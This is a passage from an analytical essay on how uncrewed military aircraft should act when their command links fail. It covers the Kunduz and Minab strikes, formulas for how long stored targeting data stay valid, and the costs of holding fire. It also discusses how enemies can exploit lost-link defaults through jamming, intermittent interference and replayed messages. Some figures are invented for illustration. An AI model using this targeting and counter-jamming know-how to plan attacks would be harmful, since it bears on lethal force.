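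It is less certain how much the missing list mattered. The crew mistook the hospital for their intended target, a building held by insurgents about 400 metres away. Government Executive's *US Blames Tech for Hospital Strike. But There's More To The Story* (2016) stressed that the crew had become disoriented and had not listened to a warning, and investigators also cited fatigue and a high pace of operations. With the list on board, the crew could have compared the coordinates under the gunsight with the protected sites, but they might have been too tired to do so. Software on an uncrewed aircraft would make the comparison every time, if it had the list and the aircraft's position.

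The attack also shows how long an urgent correction can take. The crew began firing at about 02:08, and from about 02:19 people at the hospital told several U.S. officials that it was under attack. Nobody was sure at first whose aircraft was responsible, and the message passed through several levels of command. The ground commander halted the strike at about 02:38, about 19 minutes after the first warning, even though people on the ground could still reach the crew by voice. The 15 minutes allowed for each change in the example may therefore be too short when the first report comes from outside the military.

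The investigators counted at least 30 dead. Doctors Without Borders later put the number at 42, a figure the U.S. military says nobody has independently verified. A memo with the *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) approves only some of the general findings and rejects the rest as unrelated to the immediate cause.

Commanders afterwards required crews to carry the list from launch and had staff verify the coordinates of this and similar facilities. According to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016), they also gave the charity detailed information for contacting the command centre directly. Direct contact could shorten those 19 minutes, but it does not help when the command centre cannot reach the aircraft.

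### Minab: a record that was years out of date

On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. As of late September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility or released its investigation. Most of what is known comes from satellite images and anonymous officials, and much of it is still provisional. Accounts differ on whether two or three missiles struck.

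The reported death toll ranges from just over 150 to 182. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students were killed. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) reports at least 165 dead. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites Iranian authorities' figure of at least 175, and Human Rights Watch matched some of the names on lists of the dead to body bags and caskets. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

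The New York Times (2026) reported the first explanation in March. People briefed on the preliminary findings said that officers at U.S. Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building as a military target. The building once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base, but satellite images showed that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. In *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, Ali and Stewart (2026) had two sources for the same explanation but could not establish how the old data came to be used.

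Later reporting suggests that the correction existed inside the U.S. government for years. According to the Los Angeles Times, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and logged remarks in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. In the last days before the war, planners were rushing to prepare more than 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by roughly 90%, and none of those who remained reviewed the site. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources, who said that the software used to develop targets carried repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them to save time.

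The role of new technology is disputed, and the age of the images is unclear. In March, officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause. By September, people involved in the investigation said that some staff had relied too much on Maven, the AI-enabled system that brings targeting data together, and had expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a finding that planners used images about seven years old in which the school did not appear, but commercial images from 2018 already show painted walls and a football pitch.

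On any of these accounts, a perfect link to the missiles would not have helped, because the people at the other end had no correction to send. Just Security places the failure at target development, when staff confirm that a proposed target is lawful. The earlier formula shows how little the flight time can add to the chance of error. If a building of this kind changes its use once in 20 years on average (an invented rate), an entry that nobody has checked for ten years has a 39% chance of being wrong. Another six hours in the air raise that by about 0.002 percentage points.

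For fixed buildings, the age of a constraint should be measured from the last time somebody checked the site. A database copied onto a weapon the night before launch may contain entries that nobody has checked for ten years. The same problem had arisen in 1999, when the CIA used outdated maps and American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The agency's director, George Tenet, told Congress that year that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were spread thin.

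Officials under pressure could dismiss the warnings that CNN's sources described and keep the target. With an expiry time measured from the last check, the target would have stayed off the list once its entry expired, until an analyst had looked at a recent picture, and any recent picture of the school would have shown the play area. Somebody senior could presumably have overridden that too, but would have had to do it for each target by name. Since the strike, according to a person familiar with the work, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has already caught some.

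## What a restrictive default costs the mission

If the expiry time on a target, a list or a line passes in flight, the vehicle does not carry out a mission it might have completed. Critics of restrictive defaults consider this a serious loss, while supporters consider it small compared with the bombing of a clinic. Who is right depends on how much harm a wrongful strike does, how often vehicles lose contact, and how much they could have achieved on their own.

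### How long a strike stays worthwhile

Let V again be the value of a proper strike, and let H be the harm done by a wrongful one, which the earlier comparison called L. If holding fire is worth nothing, and p is the chance that a relevant constraint has changed since the last update, striking pays only while

p < V / (V + H).

Since p grows with the age of the data as 1 − exp(−rate × age), the condition becomes exp(−rate × age) > H / (V + H). Taking logarithms gives

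age < ln(1 + V/H) / rate.

The right-hand side is the time at which permission to strike expires. At the invented rate of 0.0167 relevant changes an hour, that is about 5.7 hours if a wrongful strike does ten times as much harm as a proper one does good (H = 10V), and 1.2 hours if it does fifty times as much (H = 50V). A vehicle whose data were already four hours old when its link failed has 1.7 hours left in the first case and none in the second.

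When H is much larger than V, the expiry time is close to V divided by the product of H and the rate, so doubling either H or the rate roughly halves it. The table uses the quiet and busy days from the earlier example, with 0.16 and 2.6 relevant changes a day, and the average of 0.4. The figures are illustrative.

| Harm of a wrongful strike | Quiet day | Average rate | Busy day |
|---|---|---|---|
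| 10V | 14 hours | 5.7 hours | 53 minutes |
| 50V | 3 hours | 1.2 hours | 11 minutes |
| 250V | 36 minutes | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |

The strike aircraft reached its radar at 08:15 with data 90 minutes old. At the average rate, its permission would still have been valid if H = 10V, but would have expired at about 07:56 if H = 50V. It would have expired before the aircraft arrived for any H above roughly 40V. That morning was busy, though, and at the busy-day rate the permission would have expired before 08:15 whether H was 10V or 50V.

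### A hundred sorties

Suppose a commander sends out 100 uncrewed aircraft, each with one target. Forty lose their links and arrive with six-hour-old data, and a restrictive default stops them from releasing weapons. With p at 9.5%, about four of the 40 would have broken a changed constraint by releasing them. The other 36 held fire needlessly, but nobody can tell on the day which aircraft those were.

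*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) calls a strike on a protected site a "protection failure" and a needless hold a "false protection". If a human operator and a machine can each veto an attack, a protected site is harmed only if both fail to recognise it, but an ordinary target is spared if either wrongly believes it is protected. When the link fails, the operator loses that veto, and a restrictive default replaces it with a permanent one. In this fleet, that produces 36 false protections to prevent four protection failures.

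Whether holding is the better choice depends on H. Carrying on would be worth about 36V − 4H, and the two options are equal at H = 9.5V. Holding is better by only 2V at H = 10V but by about 154V at H = 50V, and carrying on is better by about 29V at H = 2V. If the 40 aircraft arrive with fresher data, 90 minutes old, holding prevents one wrongful strike and 39 proper ones.

### Three assumptions behind the threshold

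The calculation uses a number for H, but nobody can look it up or calculate it, because choosing it is a moral judgement. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which models how people and automated weapons share decisions, likewise assigns a "very high cost" to mistaking a civilian for a target. A lawyer, a pilot and a patient in the clinic would choose different values, and whoever sets the expiry time has chosen a value, even if they never write it down.

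The formula can at least expose inconsistent choices. In the example, a change takes 15 minutes to reach a vehicle even when its link is working perfectly, so at the average rate, anyone who puts H above about 240V should forbid the strike even then. A force that strikes with a working link therefore accepts some risk to a clinic, and it can't justify holding without a link by saying that no such risk is acceptable. The loss of human contact is a better argument for holding than the age of the data, because a person who is still in contact may notice ambulances on the video and call off the attack.

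H also varies with the constraint, which is a further reason for separate expiry times.

The second assumption is that holding is worth nothing. Commanders can often fly the sortie again, and the vehicle may meanwhile be shot down. If W is the value of holding, the limit becomes

age < ln[(V + H) / (H + W)] / rate.

If four in five held strikes can be repeated, as in the earlier comparison, W is 0.8V and the limit for H = 10V falls from 5.7 hours to 1.1. The fleet would eventually carry out 29 of the 36 strikes it held needlessly and lose the other seven. If 40% of the repeat sorties also lose their links and hold, those 29 strikes would take about 48 more flights.

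Danger to the vehicle, by contrast, raises the limit. Suppose nobody can repeat the strike, the aircraft is worth five proper strikes, and circling while it waits for the link adds a 10% chance of losing it. W is then −0.5V and the limit rises to 8.8 hours. Only the risk added by waiting counts, because an aircraft that strikes must also fly home. Combining this danger with the chance to repeat the strike makes W 0.3V and the limit about four hours. A loitering munition that cannot land is lost whether it strikes or waits, so its price counts only when a repeat strike needs a second one.

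The third assumption is that a vehicle can strike as well without a communications link as with one. Many vehicles cannot strike without a link, so a default that forbids it does not reduce what they can do for the mission.

### How often links fail in combat

Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer, spent six months on a Ukrainian team flying first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive quadcopters that an operator steers by video. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, he reports that 43% of sorties hit their target. Enemy jamming brought down 31%, Ukrainian jammers that the team had not been warned about another 3% or so, and interference from other drones at least 3%.

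Together those three causes account for about 37 sorties in 100, close to the 40 in the invented fleet. That figure measures how often a lost-link rule would have applied, not how much the rule would have harmed the mission. Jajcay's drones carried no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation, so a drone that lost its signal could not have completed the mission under any rule. Hills and buildings block the signal near the ground, so operators sometimes flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and hoped that inertia would carry it there.

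The tally also leaves out missions that the team refused because it knew of jamming, bad weather or technical faults. Jajcay puts the success rate at 20 to 30% when those are counted. Small Wars Journal (2026) gives a typical range of 20 to 50% from fragmentary Ukrainian reports, with large differences between units and sectors, so one team's rate is a poor guide to another's.

The figures for larger drones are less relevant. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* cites the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, on Russian attacks with Shahed-type long-range drones. That share covers losses to every kind of electronic warfare, and these drones mostly fly to stored coordinates, so it does not measure how often command links are lost.

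These rates also go out of date quickly. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study with 38 interviews, describes a move from analogue radio to digital links that hop between frequencies, and to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. In 2023 FPV drones worked mainly around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and jammers could not cover the whole band. An operator planning for 2027 could reasonably expect fewer lost links than Jajcay saw if the jammers stayed the same, but they will change too.

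### What a vehicle can do without its link

Some drones can now finish an attack on their own if the data link fails after a human has chosen the target. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* gives the example of the TFL-1, a Ukrainian system. As of mid-2026, Russian jamming had not kept up with this kind of guidance, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school.

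The best-known estimate of the value of autonomous navigation is Kateryna Bondar's, in CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She found that it raised the rate of successful engagements from 10–20% to 70–80%, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The rate rises because the software removes the need for both a stable link and a skilled operator.

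Her figures and Jajcay's together give a rough estimate of the hits lost. If the 37 sorties his team lost to jamming and interference had used drones able to finish alone, and 75% of them had succeeded, they would have added about 28 hits to the 43. A default that forbade drones to finish without a link would have prevented those 28 hits. The estimate is probably too high, since the 75% describes flights in general and the 37 were the ones in the worst conditions.

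Most of the team's sorties were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit, and Jajcay estimates that fewer than 10% of the missions required an FPV drone. A sortie cost about $500 and a mortar shell less than $100. When a cheaper weapon can do the same job, W is close to V and the mission loses little by holding.

In return, a restrictive default would have prevented very few breaches of changed constraints. His sorties took about 15 minutes from request to impact in good conditions. At the average rate, data 15 minutes old have a 0.4% chance of missing a relevant change. The greater danger in such short flights is that the software hits the wrong thing. In January 2024, footage showed a Russian Lancet-3 locking on to an armoured vehicle, then turning aside at the last moment and striking a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). An expiry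 time would not have prevented this error, which could have happened with every constraint on board up to date.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, gave teams of larger aircraft more freedom. Its CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) developed software that lets uncrewed aircraft share information and divide up tasks when they lose contact with their commander. In a three-week test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in 2018, a human commander set the objectives for up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. Testers then cut off the aircraft's communications and satellite navigation for long periods while the team looked for planned targets and for new ones that appeared behind a simulated air defence network. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports that the aircraft "retained mission plan intent"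 and kept pursuing their objectives.

In February 2019, six RQ-23 Tigershark drones and up to 14 virtual aircraft flew four demonstration runs at the same site, again without communications or satellite navigation at times. According to DARPA (2019), aircraft had previously reverted to their last programmed mission when the link failed. The demonstration therefore contrasted wider discretion with following the last orders, and nobody flew the same runs with a team that held fire or returned home. DARPA announced successes but did not publish how many targets the aircraft engaged, missed or engaged wrongly.

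The use of simulated jamming also limits the results. *The DARPA CODE White Force Network* (Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim, 2017) describes the programme's test system. When an aircraft came too close to an imaginary jammer, onboard software intercepted each incoming message before the autonomy software could process it. This let testers cut a link at a chosen moment without disturbing anyone else's radio. Real interference is messier, with links that only partly work.

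For the next phase, the three also planned to add simulated targets after the aircraft's recognition software had processed the camera data. Such a test can show how a team shares out targets it has recognised, but not whether the software would mistake a bus for a missile launcher. The Tigersharks also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the intended aircraft, although the testers scaled the virtual threats to match.

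CODE's aircraft were supposed to engage targets "under established rules of engagement", according to DARPA's summary page for the programme, *CODE*. The published accounts describe new threats and targets but no change to those rules while the aircraft were out of contact. The flights are therefore evidence about V but not about H.

### The bombs that fell on a fail-safe point

On 15 December 2020, an American F-16 released two modified Small Diameter Bombs in the first flight test of the Golden Horde programme, which aimed to make weapons cooperate after release. The bombs made contact with each other and detected a satellite-navigation jammer. Using rules that a mission planner had loaded beforehand, they rejected the jammer as a lower priority and together selected the two most important targets, but both then flew to a fail-safe location instead.

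A mistake on the ground caused the event, which can look like the result of a restrictive default after a lost link. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies*, someone had put an improper software load on the weapons, so the new target locations never reached their navigation systems. The bombs could still communicate with each other throughout.

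The fault does show how such a fallback behaves. The navigation system received no new coordinates, so it used the stored point, as it would have done if a radio had failed. Two bombs were used up, and neither chosen target was hit. In a war, the fail-safe point would also have to stay empty for as long as the bomb might fall there, so it is another stored location that can go out of date.

Engineers corrected the software, and in the second test four bombs attacked several targets at coordinated times, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration*. In the last test the bombs acted on a target update from outside the group, and the laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* presents this as a link to the wider command network. The bombs do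 not need a default when such a message gets through. The laboratory has not reported a test in which it cut that outside link and changed a rule.

### Recent trials of combat jets

The U.S. Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called collaborative combat aircraft, to accompany its fighters, and they already operate under something close to a ban on firing without contact. In 2026 one of them, a YFQ-44A, fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release one. Read strictly, that rules out releasing a weapon once the link is down. But General Dale White, who oversees the programme, described aircraft that carry out the firing sequence autonomously within limits set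 by a pilot. Those limits might cover a shot that the pilot approved seconds before losing contact. The Air Force has reported no results for a lost link.

Other trials tested autonomy over working links. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *GA-ASI, US Air Force demonstrate advanced crewed-uncrewed teaming* describes one in which an MQ-20 drone, paired with an F-35, used mission logic and constraints stored on board to turn a pilot's brief commands, such as to move to a new position, into detailed manoeuvres. The trial relied on beyond-line-of-sight communications. It is good evidence that an aircraft can store intent and limits in a usable form, but it does not show how long those limits remain safe to use.

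### When the rest of the team can take over

The fleet calculation assumes that no other aircraft can take over a target. In a group, another vehicle may be able to take over a silent one's job, which raises the value of holding. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) describes a design that allows for this. Each drone sends a regular signal, and if the signal stops for too long, the coordination software removes that drone from the list of available drones. Drones returning to base fly at separate altitudes assigned in advance, so they don't collide during a mass return.

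Removing the silent drone from the list makes sense only if the others know what it will do. If it is still attacking under its last orders when a second drone takes over its target, the group wastes a weapon or the second drone is caught in the blast. A restrictive default lets the rest of the group safely assume that a silent member will not strike, a benefit the formula omits.

Simulations of such groups mostly study broken links between the drones rather than between the drones and a headquarters. *CC-OPI* (2026) simulates six to 16 drones dividing up search-and-rescue tasks over a field 10 km square, with lost messages, hills that block signals and new tasks arriving during the mission. But every drone learns of each new task as soon as it arrives, and only the bargaining over who takes it depends on communication. An unreachable strike aircraft would not learn of the new task. The drones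 also have unlimited endurance and never fail, so the simulation cannot show what happens when a vehicle runs low on fuel while it waits for instructions.

*A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026), a review, cites one study in which groups that had learned to coordinate under simulated jamming succeeded 40% more often than groups using traditional methods. According to the review, designs that need no communication cannot be jammed but coordinate less efficiently. Operating without contact therefore makes coordination less efficient even when every vehicle carries on.

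More autonomy does not always bring more success. In *Simulating autonomous drone behaviors in an anti-access area denial (A2AD) environment*, Martinez, Champagne and LaCasse (2024) simulated drones, attack helicopters and long-range artillery fighting enemy air defences, and varied how far the drones could act alone, cooperate and adapt. Low levels of autonomy raised survivability by 20.74% and damage to the enemy by 5.52%. The results suggest, but do not prove, that a modest amount of autonomy brings most of the benefit. If so, a default that removes only the riskiest freedoms might reduce mission success only slightly. But the experiment varied the drones' abilities, not their response to a lost link.

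### Four kinds of mission

The loss caused by the same default varies most between missions. The table applies the formula with H = 10V and invented values for the other variables.

| Mission | Value of holding, W | Relevant changes an hour | Permission to fire lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Nothing to hold | 0.0167 | Not needed |
| Strike on a fixed target | 0.8V | 0.0167 | 1.1 hours |
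| Strike on a moving target | 0 | 0.167 | 34 minutes |
| Defence against attack | −10V | 0.0167 | No limit |

A ban on weapons release does not affect a reconnaissance aircraft, which fires nothing, but an order to go home can end its whole mission. The aircraft uses its stored data mostly to know which airspace is clear. Losing contact causes other problems. *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) points out that drones spread out to cover more ground, which weakens the links between them, and that a drone that does not know where the others have been may search the same place again. A drone's pictures may also arrive too late. Still, the case for continuing without contact is strongest for reconnaissance, as it was for Corbett's camera drones.

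For a bridge or a fixed radar, a strict expiry time does little harm to the mission, and the 1.1 hours in the table is short because a repeat attempt is nearly as good. The exceptions are strikes that other operations depend on, such as one against a radar that must be off the air before crewed bombers arrive at 08:20.

Holding may forfeit the only chance to act against a moving target. The table also uses the tenfold increase in relevant changes from the earlier example of an aircraft searching a wide area, so the expiry time is short in the case where each hold does the most harm to the mission. The target's position goes out of date even faster, since a launcher driving at 40 km/h can be nearly 7 km away after ten minutes. The formula does not account for this movement.

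In defence, holding fire can do more harm than a wrongful shot. If letting a missile through does as much harm as a wrongful shot, W equals −H and the expiry time is infinite. *Shepherd Grid Strategy* (2025) simulated groups of interceptors that kept formation from memory when messages between them were lost. With 20 to 40% of messages lost, they succeeded in 85 to 90% of missions, against 45 to 50% for interceptors that relied on constant coordination. Their targets were hostile drones, to which a no-strike list hardly applies, and the simulation does not account for the harm of mistakenly shooting down a friendly aircraft that crosses the area.

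The Navy has tried something similar with real aircraft. In a trial reported in Seapower's *Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, software-flown BQM-177A target drones defended assigned areas against simulated intruders while out of the remote operator's sight. An aircraft out of sight may still be in radio contact, so the trial did not test operation without communications.

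### The comparison still to be made

None of these tests or simulations directly measures what the mission loses under a restrictive default. The side-by-side trial suggested earlier for the six steps could do so if testers counted both the proper strikes missed by holding fire and the wrongful strikes made by carrying on.

Flight trials have too few runs to measure how often wrongful strikes happen. If each of CODE's four runs in 2019 had ended in one strike, and the testers had changed constraints often enough to give the 9.5% chance of a wrongful strike used above, there would still have been a two-in-three chance of no wrongful strike. It would take about 30 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and hundreds to estimate the rate reliably.

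Simulation is the practical way to get those numbers, and one existing study comes close to the design needed. *Simulating Human-Autonomous Aircraft Teams in an Anti-Access Area Denial (A2AD) Environment* (Kaminski, 2024), a master's thesis at the U.S. Air Force's graduate school, models uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed fighters against enemy air defences. It varies what the uncrewed aircraft do after the enemy shoots down the fighter leading them, when strikes happen and how visible the weapons are. It then compares how much the team destroys and how many aircraft survive under every combination of these settings. To measure how a restrictive default affects the mission, a researcher would have to add holding fire to the tactics, move a coordination line or add a hospital after the fighter is lost, and count the strikes that break the new rule.

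## Whether an enemy can exploit the default

In the fleet calculation, the 40 lost links occurred by chance and were spread evenly over 100 targets. In a war, the enemy causes many such losses, and it puts its jammers near whatever it most wants to keep. Critics of restrictive defaults therefore object that a vehicle that holds fire when it loses its link gives the enemy a sanctuary wherever its jamming reaches.

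### What a jammer protects

Suppose the 40 targets with jammers are each worth 3V, three times as much as an ordinary target, and the chance of a missed change stays at 9.5%. If a wrongful strike does harm H = 10V, carrying on is now better than holding fire by about 71V, whereas holding fire was slightly better when links were lost at random. The break-even value of H rises from 9.5V to about 29V, so someone who puts H at 50V would still hold fire.

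Jamming also makes waiting less attractive. In the earlier table, permission to strike a fixed target lasted only 1.1 hours because commanders could repeat four in five held strikes. But a jammer that stays beside the radar will jam the second aircraft too. If no repeat can succeed, the limit rises to 5.7 hours.

But an enemy can also exploit the opposite default. If it knows that silent aircraft carry on, it can cut their links and then move a launcher into a town, so that the aircraft miss the changes that matter. Relevant changes then happen more often than average. At the busy-day rate, the 5.7 hours fall to 53 minutes, slightly less than the 1.1 hours calculated without considering the enemy.

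A default that takes effect quickly makes it easier for the enemy to create a sanctuary. Suppose the strike aircraft flies at 400 km/h and a jammer beside the radar reaches 20 km, so the aircraft spends its last three minutes without a link. If its weapons lock as soon as the aircraft loses contact, a small jammer is enough to protect the radar. With the 30-minute lease from the earlier example, the data are 18 minutes old on arrival and the weapons still work. To make the lease run out, the enemy would have to cut the link 15 minutes before arrival, when the aircraft is 100 km away, or attack the satellite or relay that carries it.

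Burak Oktenli's June article for the Modern War Institute proposed the more exposed kind of default. The weapon would pause for a fixed period before a high-stakes action and abort if authorization did not arrive in that time. An enemy could stop the action just by blocking the link during the pause.

### Working under the jammer

Oktenli answers the sanctuary objection in the later Modern War Institute article that introduced permission flapping. He argues that the enemy is already attacking sensors, timing, navigation and communications, and that leaving a weapon's permissions unchanged does not defeat those attacks. Giving a weapon full authority on degraded evidence, he writes, "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He is right that jamming does not make an attack near a clinic any safer. But the military loss remains, because a radar that the aircraft may not bomb keeps tracking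 other aircraft.

The minimum tasks that Oktenli wants planners to write before launch recover part of that loss. How much they recover depends on whether anyone else can use what the vehicle finds. In the example, the aircraft photographs the radar at 08:15 and could be back in contact by about 09:30. If the radar had not moved, artillery or a cruise missile could then attack it, since neither needs a link after launch. In that case, the jammer would have protected the radar from one kind of weapon for a little over an hour. A mobile launcher would probably have moved by 09:30.

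A jammer also reveals its position when it transmits. By late 2024, Ukrainian forces seemed to be using munitions that target jammers, according to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2024). Oktenli would let some types of target stay eligible if several onboard sensors agree, and an active jammer is a good candidate because its signal is current evidence that it is a jammer. The stored no-strike list may still be wrong about nearby buildings, and an enemy that expects such attacks can park its jammers near protected sites.

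### When the link comes back

Suppose the software allows an attack whenever at least half of the last 20 messages got through. If reception hovers around half, permission switches on and off every few seconds, and the aircraft may release a weapon while permission is on.

Engineers use hysteresis to prevent this kind of switching. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 does not switch when the temperature wobbles around 19. A weapon could likewise lose permission when reception falls below 50% and regain it only above 90%.

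Designers can also require good readings to last for some time before the aircraft regains permission. Suppose the aircraft checks its link every ten seconds, and each check has a one-in-ten chance of getting through the jamming. If one success were enough to restore permission, the aircraft would regain it within five minutes 96% of the time. Requiring six successes in a row would reduce that chance to about 1 in 44,000.

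Deliberate interference is harder to handle than chance interference because an enemy can choose when it happens. Oktenli warns that intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. If one good reading restores full permission, the enemy can influence when the weapon is allowed to act. This is another reason for his rule that permissions should shrink at once and return slowly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots in general, has a similar rule that a robot should resume only after the fault is resolved and the robot's authority is renewed, and that designers should limit how many times it tries to recover by itself.

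Quick recovery suits other machines. *JW-ASTClaw* (2026) describes software for a remote solar telescope that switches to a simpler mode after three failed attempts to reach its language model and returns to full operation after one success. For the telescope, a mistaken return risks a poor observation, and separate safety checks still examine every command.

### Interrupting the recovery

An enemy can also exploit slow recovery. Suppose headquarters sends the aircraft an update every minute for ten hours, each describing the rules as they stood 15 minutes earlier, and the enemy can block 60 of these 600 updates.

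In *The Freshness Game*, Banerjee and Ulukus (2023) worked out how a jammer with a limited budget should use it to make information as old as possible. If the sender picks at random, with fixed probabilities, whom to update in each time slot, the jammer should block one receiver in consecutive slots, because age accumulates during a gap. If the jammer wanted only to reduce the number of messages delivered, it could block any 60 slots. In the example, an unbroken hour of jamming makes the data 30 minutes old after 15 minutes, and a 30-minute lease then keeps the weapons locked for the other 45. If the enemy scatters the 60 blocked minutes, the data are never more than about 17 minutes old and the weapons never lock.

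A different rule could replace the lease, ending permission at the first missed update and restoring it after ten unbroken minutes of contact. The enemy could then block every tenth minute, so contact would never last more than nine minutes at a time. The weapons would stay locked for almost the whole ten hours, even though nine in ten updates arrived.

For stored constraints, the age of the data is a better test than unbroken contact. This is compatible with Oktenli's rule if designers end permission when a lease expires, rather than when one message is missed. Persistence matters more for evidence from the weapon's own sensors, because a target track that looks good for a second may be wrong or the result of deception. An authenticated message from headquarters is just as reliable after a minute of interference as after a minute of clear contact.

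Long blackouts are hard to plan for because the enemy gains by varying their length. In *A Dynamic Jamming Game for Real-Time Status Updates* (2018), the attacker's best choice is to make the jamming time as variable as possible. A blackout adds to the average age of the information received roughly in proportion to the square of its length, so an even mix of no jamming and 60-minute blackouts adds about twice as much as constant 30-minute ones. The length of the last blackout is therefore a poor guide for an aircraft that loiters in the hope of regaining contact.

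### Genuine messages that are out of date

The first messages to arrive after a blackout may be old. A relay may have held them in a queue, or an enemy may have recorded genuine messages and sent them again (a replay).

Authentication doesn't solve this problem. A cryptographic signature shows that headquarters wrote the message and that nobody has altered it since, but it shows the same for a message that arrives an hour late. Version numbers help more, because an aircraft that holds version 13 of the airspace data can reject a late copy of version 12.

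Checking that an update is genuine and newer than the copy on board is not enough when the aircraft has missed several changes. Suppose it took off with version 11, then missed version 12, which opened a closed zone, and version 13, which closed it again. If version 12 now arrives from a relay's queue, it passes both checks, but following it would send the aircraft into a closed zone. The aircraft therefore also needs the time stamp from the six-step rule, which would show how old the message is.

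A stricter test for changes that loosen constraints would close most of the remaining gap. Before accepting such a change, the aircraft could send headquarters a random number and wait for a signed reply containing it, which an enemy could not have recorded earlier. This exchange needs a two-way link, and transmitting may reveal the aircraft's position. Headquarters could instead broadcast signed, timed confirmations that the aircraft only has to receive, but the aircraft would then depend on its own clock, which is the weak point of any lease.

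Obeying a late change that tightens the constraints usually means only a missed opportunity, so the aircraft can obey it without the extra exchange. It must still check the signature, because if it accepted any prohibition as the cautious choice, an enemy could protect its radars by transmitting false reports of clinics, without jamming anything.

The earlier loitering example shows why the tests have to be used together. The link failed again at 07:50, before the new fire support coordination line was ready to send, and the aircraft set off for the radar with the old one. A version check would have passed, since the aircraft held the newest line that headquarters had published. But the last update described the rules as of 07:35, so under the lease, permission would have expired at 08:05, before the aircraft reached the radar at about 09:00.

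Under Oktenli's condition, a restored permission lasts only as long as the evidence for it. An approval would also become void if the target track, the navigation solution, the software model or the stored policy changed before the weapon fired. On a busy day this could cancel approvals every few minutes, unless designers tie each approval only to the constraints that affect that attack.

Information from the vehicle needs checking too. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes a design for office computing in which a software agent that has been cut off works from its local copy. When it reconnects, its changes go through signature and quarantine checks, and any conflict is resolved using the reference source. Headquarters could similarly have an analyst check a returning aircraft's report of ambulances before anyone edits the no-strike list.

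### Links that are harder to jam

Better communications could make much of this unnecessary. *Age of Information in the Presence of an Adversary* (2022) compares a sender that has one channel with a sender that can switch between several. Against a jammer with a limited budget, the average age of the receiver's information keeps growing with the length of the operation only when the sender has one channel. If the sender picks one of five channels at random for each message and the jammer can block only one, four messages in five get through on average, and the chance of losing ten in a row is about one in ten million. A jammer strong enough to block all five channels would remove this protection.

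A system from RTX's BBN Technologies can switch between links automatically. In an exercise described in a company statement on ASDNews, it kept four separate sites connected. When jamming hit a high-capacity link, the system moved to the next one without an operator. The statement gives no figures for delay or lost data and does not mention a link to an uncrewed aircraft in flight.

A low-capacity link may be enough to update constraints. Suppose a signed change to a no-strike list takes 1,000 bits. At 100 bits a second, far too slow for video, it would arrive in ten seconds. An aircraft that nobody can steer remotely could therefore still receive a new clinic's coordinates. Relays can extend the link, but each one adds a queue in which a message can become outdated while it waits.

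Some small drones trail fibre-optic cables, but these suit short flights better than flights more than an hour from base. Satellite links are more vulnerable than cables, and Breaking Defense described Russia as increasingly successful at degrading Starlink. Even a link that survives may not restore human judgement, because operators in Ukraine report more engagements than they can meaningfully review, according to the Lieber Institute.

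Supporters of autonomy doubt that communication links are reliable. According to an article in War on the Rocks, devices that disrupt satellite navigation can cost a few dozen dollars, and without a stable link the only option is to give the machine enough onboard intelligence to operate on its own. That intelligence can steer the vehicle in place of an operator, but it can't supply the information in an update the vehicle never received.

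### When the enemy knows the rule

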